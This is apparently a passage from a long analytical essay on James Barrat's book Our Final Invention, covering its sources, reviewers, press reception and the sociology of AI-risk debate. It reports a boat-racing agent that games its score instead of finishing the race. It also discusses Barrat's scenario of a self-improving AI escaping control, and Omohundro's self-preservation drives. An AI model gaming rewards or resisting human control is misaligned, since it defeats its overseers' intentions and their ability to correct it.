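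Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Metz reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house in 2010. Thiel's firm then invested in DeepMind, which the two men founded with Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was another early investor and also gave money to the Singularity Institute. He later endorsed *Our Final Invention*. The publisher Quercus quotes him as saying, "I wish it was science fiction, but I know it's not".

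Very few people had heard of DeepMind in about 2011, but Barrat knew or could easily have met several of those who had. They may have kept quiet because the company wanted them to. Or they may have mentioned DeepMind without Barrat seeing its importance, since it was then a start-up with no published results, much like Vicarious, which Founders Fund had also backed.

He could also have found Legg's opinions without being introduced to him. In June 2011 LessWrong published an interview in which Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50% and called AI "my number 1 risk for this century". Legg said the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he did not think anyone had a good estimate.

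This would have been an excellent quotation for Barrat. Legg was building the technology and was frightened of it, and his refusal to give a single figure was more honest than most forecasts. But he would not have been an independent witness, because he had been reading and meeting the same people for about ten years and took their arguments to DeepMind. When Google bought the company, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. To learn whether the argument persuaded anyone outside that group, a reporter had to ask Hinton, LeCun, Bengio or Ng.

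### What the interviews would have added

Barrat writes about goals as if someone types them in. The Busy Child pursues whatever goals "it's programmed to fulfill". DeepMind's Atari system acquired its behaviour in a different way.

The system sees the last four frames of the game as raw pixels. For every move it could make, a neural network estimates the points it will eventually collect, a number that researchers call Q. Mitchell explains that in an older version of the method, the program kept these estimates in a table, and that DeepMind replaced the table with a network. After each move, the system works out a better estimate from what has just happened:

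target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points the move earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move available in the new situation s′. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later points count for less. Suppose the system estimated 5 points from moving left. It earns 1 point and now estimates 6 from its best next move. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The system adjusts the weights to bring its estimate for moving left in that situation a little closer to 6.4. It repeats this over millions of frames.

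DeepMind's engineers chose the score as the measure of success, so Barrat was partly right that people supply the goal. But nobody told the system to keep the ball in play, and the finished network has no line of code labelled "goal" that the engineers could replace with "friendliness". They would have to train it again with a different reward and check what it learned. The network would also have no explicit goal of the kind Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and protect.

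A program that learns from a score can cause disaster in a more ordinary way than the Busy Child's escape, because the score may not measure what people want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, while the boat caught fire and hit other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players, on average, without finishing the race. The experiment came too late for Barrat, but a researcher in reinforcement learning could have described the problem to him in 2012.

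A similar story was available to him in the chapter that contains Yudkowsky's line about atoms. The US Army supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to recognise cloudy weather instead, because all the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days. The story is probably a legend, since nobody has traced the original experiment, but it shows that the circle knew a network might learn something other than what its trainers intended. The deep learning researchers could have given Barrat real cases of this.

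They could also have told him how much learning depends on data and computing power. Barrat did include data, but he got the quantity wrong. His Busy Child takes in exabytes of it, and one exabyte is a billion billion characters. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At four characters per token, that is roughly one seventeen-thousandth of an exabyte.

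He made the opposite error with computing power. The Busy Child's computer performs 36.8 million billion operations a second, fast enough to have trained the 2012 ImageNet network in about 13 seconds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 45 million times as much computation as that network. Barrat's computer would have needed about 18 years to train GPT-4, yet the Busy Child takes two days to become a thousand times more intelligent than any person. The comparison is not exact, since the Busy Child improves an existing program instead of training a new one, but it shows how little a single supercomputer can do when progress comes from training larger networks.

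The ImageNet team needed only three people and two graphics cards, which at first seems to support Barrat's worry about small groups. But Google had bought their company within six months and DeepMind within sixteen. Mitchell puts DeepMind's price at about $650 million, and Amy Webb, in *The Big Nine* (2019), at nearly $600 million. Barrat could not have learned from Novamente how a large company behaves when it owns such a laboratory.

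Webb describes how Google's enthusiasm for DeepMind's long-term research gave way to pressure for income. DeepMind turned to health care and obtained the records of 1.6 million British hospital patients without asking for their consent. The UK's data regulator found the arrangement unlawful in 2017. The risk in this story comes from a company's need to justify what it paid, not from anyone losing control of a machine, and it begins long before superintelligence.

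### What Barrat got right about neural networks

Barrat saw that neural networks were hard to understand and that this mattered for safety. In chapter 7 he calls them "black box" systems and says "Nobody understands" what happens between input and output. Few general readers had come across this idea in 2013, and it is still one of the main problems in making AI safe.

But Barrat's explanation is muddled. He lists the network's weights and the activity of its neurons among the inputs, although they are inside the black box. Engineers can read all of these numbers but cannot easily tell what they mean. Erik, a Goodreads reviewer who describes himself as a scientist and engineer, complained that Barrat's account of black-box methods showed he did not really understand them.

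Barrat also goes too far when he concludes that nobody can "ever" predict the output of such systems or verify that they are safe, and he has no argument for "ever". Given the same input and settings, a network normally produces the same answer, and engineers can measure how often it is wrong. Situations they have not tested are the main difficulty. Researchers have since made some progress on looking inside networks. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity in one of its language models that matched recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The company said this was only a small part of what the model had learned, and Barrat's claim that "nobody understands" these systems is still mostly true.

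### What the interviews would have taken away

If Barrat had interviewed the leading deep learning researchers, his book would probably have been less frightening. In 2015 Ng said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio told *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 that people were greatly overestimating the progress researchers had made. LeCun warned in 2013 that exaggerated claims had damaged AI several times. Hinton's forecast of 2070 at the earliest would also have been reassuring.

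These remarks came after Barrat's reporting, when the method had already begun to succeed, so the same people were unlikely to have been more alarmed in 2011. Their views would have given the book's readers good reason to doubt that superintelligence was a decade or two away, and would have undermined Barrat's statement that AI researchers were behind his book.

These researchers would have done less to weaken the argument about control. Ng's comparison is about priorities and gives no reason to think that a superintelligent machine would be safe. Stuart Russell answered it by imagining a project to move the human race to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe when they arrived. His reply is fair if researchers are trying to build such a machine, though in 2015 Ng could have answered that nobody had the means to build one.

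### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Later that month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the end of 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

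His reasons came partly from his own work. A large language model had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to hold thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, so he began to suspect that backpropagation was a better way of learning than the brain's. Digital systems can also share what they learn much faster than people, who have to teach each other in words. If 10,000 copies of a model are each trained on something different, combining the changes to their weights gives every copy what all of them learned. Neither reason depends on a machine rewriting its own program, as the Busy Child does.

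Bengio argued in his May 2023 essay "How Rogue AIs may Arise" that brains are biological machines, so computers should eventually be able to match them and would then have further advantages in speed and memory. He also made Omohundro's argument about self-preservation in different words. In 2023 Sutskever, who had worked with Hinton on ImageNet and later co-founded OpenAI, began co-leading a team there to find ways of controlling superintelligence.

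LeCun did not follow them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and he had seen the same results. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He thought that language models lacked the understanding of the physical world that an intelligent machine would need, and that people would not release a machine they had found dangerous.

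These changes of view support Barrat's case more than the agreement of two more of Yudkowsky's colleagues would have. Hinton and Bengio were outside Barrat's network of sources, knew the technology far better than he did, and had earlier been much less worried. They were not fully independent by 2023, though. Bengio has said that he had read Russell's 2019 book on the subject, and by 2023 any AI researcher would have met Bostrom's arguments many times.

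Their skill in building networks also did not make them good forecasters. When Hinton changed his mind, he admitted that he had been wrong about the dates for years, and he could be wrong again. If Barrat had quoted him in 2013, readers would have understood expert opinion better but, by Hinton's later judgement, the danger less well.

### Barrat's 2023 preface and 2025 book

Barrat's publishers reissued *Our Final Invention* in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought language models to a mass audience. The contents list shows a "Preface to the 2023 Edition" before an introduction and sixteen chapters, from "The Busy Child" to "AGI 2.0", so Barrat's account of the new systems would be mainly in the preface.

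Quercus says the book "predicted much of the artificial 'intelligence explosion' that is now ripping through our culture". Good used that term for a runaway process, but the boom of 2023 came from people training larger networks on more data, which Barrat hardly discusses in the extracts. Barrat did predict rapid progress, huge investment and systems that nobody fully understands, and the publisher could have credited him with those predictions without borrowing Good's term.

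In September 2025 Barrat published a second book, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*. The description on his Goodreads page mentions "exclusive interviews with leading AI researchers and ethicists" but does not list them. The description focuses on large technology companies, systems that produce convincing false statements, and builders who struggle to understand what they have made. Interviews with deep learning researchers could have brought these subjects into the first book.

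The endorsements still come largely from people with ties to the old circle. Omohundro and Tallinn praise the new book, as do Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who was once a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, and Marcus, who had spoken at its Summit. Endorsers are not necessarily sources, and publishers naturally ask people who already know an author. These four disagree in public about how close the danger is. Marcus writes that AGI may be "years or even decades" away, and Omohundro writes that he believes the problems have solutions.

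## What readers and reviewers took AI risk to be

Most people who picked up *Our Final Invention* in 2013 knew of superintelligent machines only from films, if at all. Barrat told them a simple story in which engineers build one machine that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than they are and keeps whatever goal it started with. Then it escapes and everyone dies. A few people in California and Oxford foresee this, but most of the engineers have never heard of them.

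The best evidence of what readers took from the book comes from reviews and recommendations. The people who write these are not typical readers, but their accounts of the book reached many people who never read it.

### A warning that became Skynet

In his first chapter, part of which appears in a Macmillan school textbook, Barrat calls it an "anthropomorphic fallacy" to conclude that a superintelligent AI will dislike people and want to kill them, like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films. He prefers to compare the AI to a farmer who ploughs up the dens of field mice without hating the mice.

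The libertarian magazine Reason titled its review *Is Skynet inevitable?* Its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, wrote that Barrat considered Skynet "practically inevitable", but Barrat had called extinction likely *if* people did not prepare very carefully. Bailey also wrote that goal-driven systems "necessarily" develop Omohundro's drives, which leaves out Omohundro's exceptions.

Bailey had some excuse, because Barrat weakens his own condition as the book goes on. Gareth John's critical review, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (2016), collects lines that show this. By page 266, Barrat writes, "If by some fluke we avoid an intelligence explosion".

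Other reviewers described the machine as a conscious enemy. The Science News reviewer wrote that an AI would become self-aware and lose interest in staying under human control, and that Barrat feared a "mortal struggle". He or she attributed the drives to "one AI researcher", which is more accurate than Barrat's "scientists". In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Air University Press, Allison Berke described Barrat's AI as "a killing machine, bent on global domination or unwittingly destroying the planet's resources". The first half of her description again resembles Skynet, but the second half is close to Omohundro's argument.

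Barrat's frequent use of the word "self-aware" also misled a careful reviewer on Quicksilber, who objected that nobody had any idea how to program conscious awareness and that plotting against humanity seemed to require it. The objection is a reasonable reply to Barrat's wording, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on consciousness.

Yudkowsky had warned Barrat against anthropomorphizing AI. On page 62 of Barrat's book, in a passage John quotes, Yudkowsky tells him that a superintelligence would not share a particular human emotion: "That is anthropomorphism. AI does not work like you do." Barrat printed the rebuke, but on page 241 he imagines a self-aware system making a "horrifying" discovery about its situation.

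The idea of a small group who saw the danger first also comes from Barrat himself. On page 158 he writes that only a minority of the AGI makers he had spoken with had read any work by MIRI, Bostrom's institute, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) or Omohundro. He concludes that they will probably rush ahead without adequate safeguards. The passage shows that Barrat talked to builders outside the circle, but he judges whether they understand the danger by whether they have read the circle's papers. An engineer could have thought hard about safety without reading any of them.

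John also names thirteen experts whose views Barrat drew on. Several of them, including Norvig, the neuroscientist Richard Granger, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the philosopher Blay Whitby, do not appear in the published extracts. John offers the names only as examples and doesn't distinguish interviews from quotations. None of the thirteen was a leading figure in deep learning.

### What else was in the book

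Barrat's account of AI risk covered more than a single runaway machine. He gave a chapter to malicious software and discussed market crashes involving automated trading, which he thought had "the elements of the kind I anticipate". He also pointed out that semi-autonomous drones were already killing dozens of people a year. In Scientific American, Baum noted that Barrat discussed at length the economic and military pressures behind AI. The Quicksilber reviewer found this part of Barrat's case persuasive, because competing companies and governments have stronger reasons to build AI quickly than to build it safely.

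Berke complained that both Barrat and Bostrom described existing systems only to support the claim that full AI was approaching. She thought the problems of controlling a superintelligence were already visible on a small scale, in questions like what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid a crash, or how Apple's Siri should answer a suicidal user.

The book devotes very little space to remedies, though it presents careful preparation as necessary for survival. Baum counted "about half a chapter" on what anyone could do, which is around eight pages, or 3% of the book, at its average chapter length. He outlined two options himself: designing AI to be safe, and preventing people from building dangerous AI. He suggested a ban on high-frequency trading as a possible start.

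Barrat also doubted the remedy his main sources were working on, writing on page 100 that giving a self-improving system permanent safe goals "just seems wishful". This counts against the idea that he simply repeated what the Singularity Institute told him. It also gave his readers even less hope than the institute offered.

The book's historical comparisons pointed the same way. McCluskey noticed that every example of advanced beings meeting less advanced ones involved Europeans and Native Americans. He suggested others, including Japan's contact with the West after centuries of isolation, and the ancient merger that put mitochondria, which supply energy, inside our cells. Japan kept its independence, and mitochondria survive in our cells today. These cases don't show that people would survive a superintelligence, but readers would have seen from them that such meetings can end in more than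 one way.

### Endorsers and reviewers

Macmillan's page for the paperback carries praise from five named people. All of them had some tie to Barrat's source network.

| Endorser | How the publisher describes him | Tie to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Vassar | Former president, Singularity Institute | Barrat's first interviewee there |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, MIRI | Ran the organisation at the centre of the book, which he also reviewed |
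| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Gave money to the institute |
| Bill Hibbard | Author of *Super-Intelligent Machines* | Research associate of the institute |
| Huw Price | Co-founder of a Cambridge centre on existential risk | Founded the centre with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees |

A bookshop customer would probably have taken the software entrepreneur, the author and the Cambridge academic on the list for three separate confirmations, though nothing in the list is scandalous. Vassar called the book "A Silent Spring for the twenty-first century", comparing it to Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides, but didn't mention that he was one of its subjects.

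Baum was more open, disclosing his ties to Barrat and MIRI and telling readers that Barrat had sent him a free advance copy in the hope of a review. He praised the book warmly but wrote "I'm not so sure" about Barrat's conviction that trouble lay ahead.

Bailey, who had no obvious tie to the circle, was much less reserved. He wrote that Barrat had "talked to all the significant American players", and the publisher printed this too. The rest of his sentence limits the claim to people trying to create "recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence", meaning general AI that repeatedly redesigns itself. Hardly anyone in America admitted to trying this in 2013, so Bailey may have been nearly right. But a general reader could easily think he meant all of America's leading AI researchers.

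The book could also move people who began as doubters. Reason's notice of the review calls Bailey a "technological optimist" whom Barrat had given a lot to think about. John Walker (2013), a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, reviewed the book in his online *Reading List*. He had been programming since the 1960s and wrote that the phrase "artificial intelligence" made him almost viscerally sceptical. He recalled that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

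Walker found a few mistakes in Barrat's book, such as a reference to "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but thought none of them damaged the argument. He was ambivalent about whether human-level AI would arrive, but found it "difficult to see" why an intelligence explosion would not follow if it did.

McCluskey, who knew Yudkowsky's writing well, thought the book's weakest claim was that an intelligence explosion would be very fast. The contrast between the two men is only one case, but it fits a general problem with Barrat's sourcing, which is that a technically able reader can check an argument for mistakes without noticing which objections the writer has left out.

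John called the book "a rhetorical tract" and accused Barrat of confirmation bias, but he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and that people should discuss them now. Even this hostile review came from an outlet with ties to Barrat's sources. It appeared on the website of the IEET, which Bostrom had co-founded with James Hughes, another expert on John's list. John wrote as a layman, and none of these reviewers worked at an AI laboratory.

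### From a newspaper column to a classroom

The website io9 published most of the chapter on the intelligence explosion from Barrat's book and told its readers they "must" read the book. In December 2013 Matt Miller released a 41-minute interview with Barrat on the website of the radio station KCRW and wrote about the book in The Washington Post the same day.

Miller's column shows how the argument changed when it was retold. To show that the people worried about AI were not cranks, he cited Tallinn and Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre with Price. He also wrote that many AI researchers assumed they could build "friendly AI", and that most of them admitted to Barrat, when pressed, that this was wishful thinking. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase for a very hard research problem that he thought most builders were ignoring, but Miller used it to describe the builders' complacency.

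Miller ended by asking President Obama to set up a commission on AI. He also repeated Barrat's remark that an alarming number of highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses to flee to. Readers could hardly check this because Barrat did not name them.

The news site Newser summarised the column within hours. John Johnson (2013) titled his summary *Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Us All* and described the people Miller cited as "big-name thinkers in the field". Neither Tallinn, a programmer, nor Rees, an astronomer, was an AI researcher.

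Elon Musk made the most famous recommendation in August 2014, when he told his Twitter followers to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also recommended Barrat's book, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The CEO Library, a site that collects such endorsements, quotes him as calling it "also worth reading". The e-book publisher Open Road Media goes further on its page, claiming that Musk named the book "one of five books everyone should read about the future". Musk may have said so elsewhere, but the tweet doesn't support it.

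Musk had a financial stake in the subject he was reading about. The Monitor mentions his investment in Vicarious, which Barrat listed among the companies trying to build human-level AI.

The textbook extract probably reached readers who would never have chosen the book. The group that owned Barrat's original publisher also published the textbook, so the extract is weaker evidence of outside interest than it might seem. But the textbook's editors treated Barrat more critically than many reviewers did. They ask students how he makes a possible future "feel inevitable and dangerous", how he establishes his own authority, and which dangers he leaves out. They also ask what he would probably propose doing about AI, since he doesn't say directly in the extract.

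On the recommendation site Shepherd, one author recalls thinking the future was "bright and sunny", partly because of Kurzweil, before learning from Barrat that superintelligence might end the human species. Barrat's own views had changed in much the same way.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

These examples show that the book reached an audience, but not whether it changed how newspapers wrote about AI. The best long-run evidence on newspaper coverage is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the organiser of the Asilomar meeting. Fast and Horvitz collected every article that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all.

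They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left over 8,000. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 15 cents to judge each one. Three workers rated every paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and marked whether it expressed any of fifteen hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI.

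Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many workers must agree before a label counted. They tested this on the fear of military AI. Accepting one vote caught every genuine case that any worker had marked, but about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Because many of the fears were rare, they chose to accept one vote.

One study of thirty years of articles found that the share mentioning AI rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The fear of losing control became more than three times as common, as a share of AI articles, as it had been in the 1980s, but it was still rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years.

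To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear of losing control rose there too. In a sample of 100 posts, the program was correct about 80% of the time when it detected this fear.

The study can't isolate the effect of Barrat's book. Coverage began to rise four years before he published it. The revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, two earlier developments that Fast and Horvitz mention, might explain the rise. One of their examples of the fear of losing control is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on their own research, which matches Markoff's report from Asilomar. At least some of the fear therefore entered the newspaper through the AI profession.

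Several other causes followed the book within about a year. Google bought DeepMind, Hollywood released *Transcendence*, and Musk and Stephen Hawking issued warnings. When the World Economic Forum published *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that December, it credited the "media buzzing" to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book. There were too few mentions a year to separate these influences by counting. A researcher would have to trace which articles cited Barrat or quoted his sources, which Fast and Horvitz did not record.

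### Who defined the problem

Sociologists of news use the term "primary definers" for people whose account of a problem comes first and lasts. Stuart Hall, Chas Critcher and colleagues used it in *The Social Production of News*, which first appeared in 1978 as part of a book on British press coverage of street robbery. Reporters work to deadlines and want to seem impartial, so they turn to people whose position gives them authority, such as police chiefs, judges and ministers. These people define the problem, and critics can reply but have to argue within that definition.

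The second half of this theory fits the coverage of superintelligence well. When Feigenbaum and Etzioni told Khatchadourian that superintelligence was far away, they were answering Bostrom's question. Hinton raised a different one, about what governments would do with AI.

The Singularity Institute had no official authority, and many academics considered it odd. It still helped define AI risk because it had a detailed account of the problem ready when hardly anyone else did. Nick Bostrom's post at Oxford and Elon Musk's fame later gave the same ideas the standing that the institute lacked.

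Vassilis Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, puts more weight on famous people. He uses "expanding experts" for people eminent in one field who make pronouncements about another. He followed their warnings about AI in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced their effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. He found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The two explanations are compatible, since celebrities can spread an argument much more widely than the people who came up with it, and Musk told his followers which books to read.

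More recent critics have studied the community that grew out of these beginnings. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose project Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has described, call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that its members' jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations give it a lasting voice in debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from their work that if a close group relies heavily on trust and reputation, its members should publish enough of their methods for outsiders to check and challenge their claims.

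*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises other scholars' complaint that ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made AI safety ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. These scholars also say that the field's focus on technology pushed aside AI's effects on society. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini write in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that people in the field often use "AI safety" mainly for preventing catastrophes involving future systems, although its obvious meaning is preventing or reducing any harm that AI systems cause.

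Money now plays a larger part than it did in Barrat's time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. The Future of Life Institute, which Barrat recommended to readers in 2017, has paid for 30 media projects on AI safety since it launched a programme for them in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A filmmaker with Barrat's interest in the subject could now apply for a grant, whereas Barrat had to invite himself to Vassar's apartment.

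Fast and Horvitz's figures do not support the critics' claim that fears of extinction crowded out other concerns, since worries about jobs and about machines without ethics grew alongside the fear of losing control. But the figures cover only one newspaper up to 2016, and crowding out may have happened later or in research funding. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Kevin Frazier (2024) doubted the community's power over policy. He noted that a Senate group's plan for AI had made headlines that month for its focus on innovation. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf (2024) suspect that a different group defines AI risk. In their introduction to a special issue of the journal First Monday, they argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in print.

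### Whether a small origin matters

Journalists who relied on the circle have a good defense, since few other people were studying the question. Transformer criticizes the field's insularity but accepts that the field worked almost alone for close to a decade. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". This explains why Barrat went to the Singularity Institute, but not why he gave so little room to informed doubters such as the Asilomar panel.

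The basic fear was also older than the circle. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more capable. The circle contributed a particular version of this fear, with a sudden takeoff and a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences.

Drexler, whose molecular machines appear in Barrat's first chapter, now objects to that version of AI risk. He says that people in AI safety have mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. He also criticises the assumption that every sufficiently capable system must resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a struggle to survive. He points out that AI systems did not evolve under the pressures that made animals this way.

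Supporters can reply that an argument's origin doesn't make it false. In 2016 Etzioni used a survey of AI researchers to argue that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell responded in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom's book had its impact because of its argument, which Etzioni had not addressed. This reply is strong where readers can examine the reasoning for themselves, as they can with the chess machine and its off switch. It is much weaker for claims they have to take on trust, such as how soon AGI will arrive or how many experts are worried, because the evidence for those claims depends mostly on which people the writer chose to cite.

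The concern eventually spread well beyond the first circle. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed the 2015 open letter, and that several thousand AI researchers signed a set of principles drawn up at a second Asilomar conference in 2017. But the letter called for safe and beneficial AI, and a researcher could sign it without believing the Busy Child scenario.
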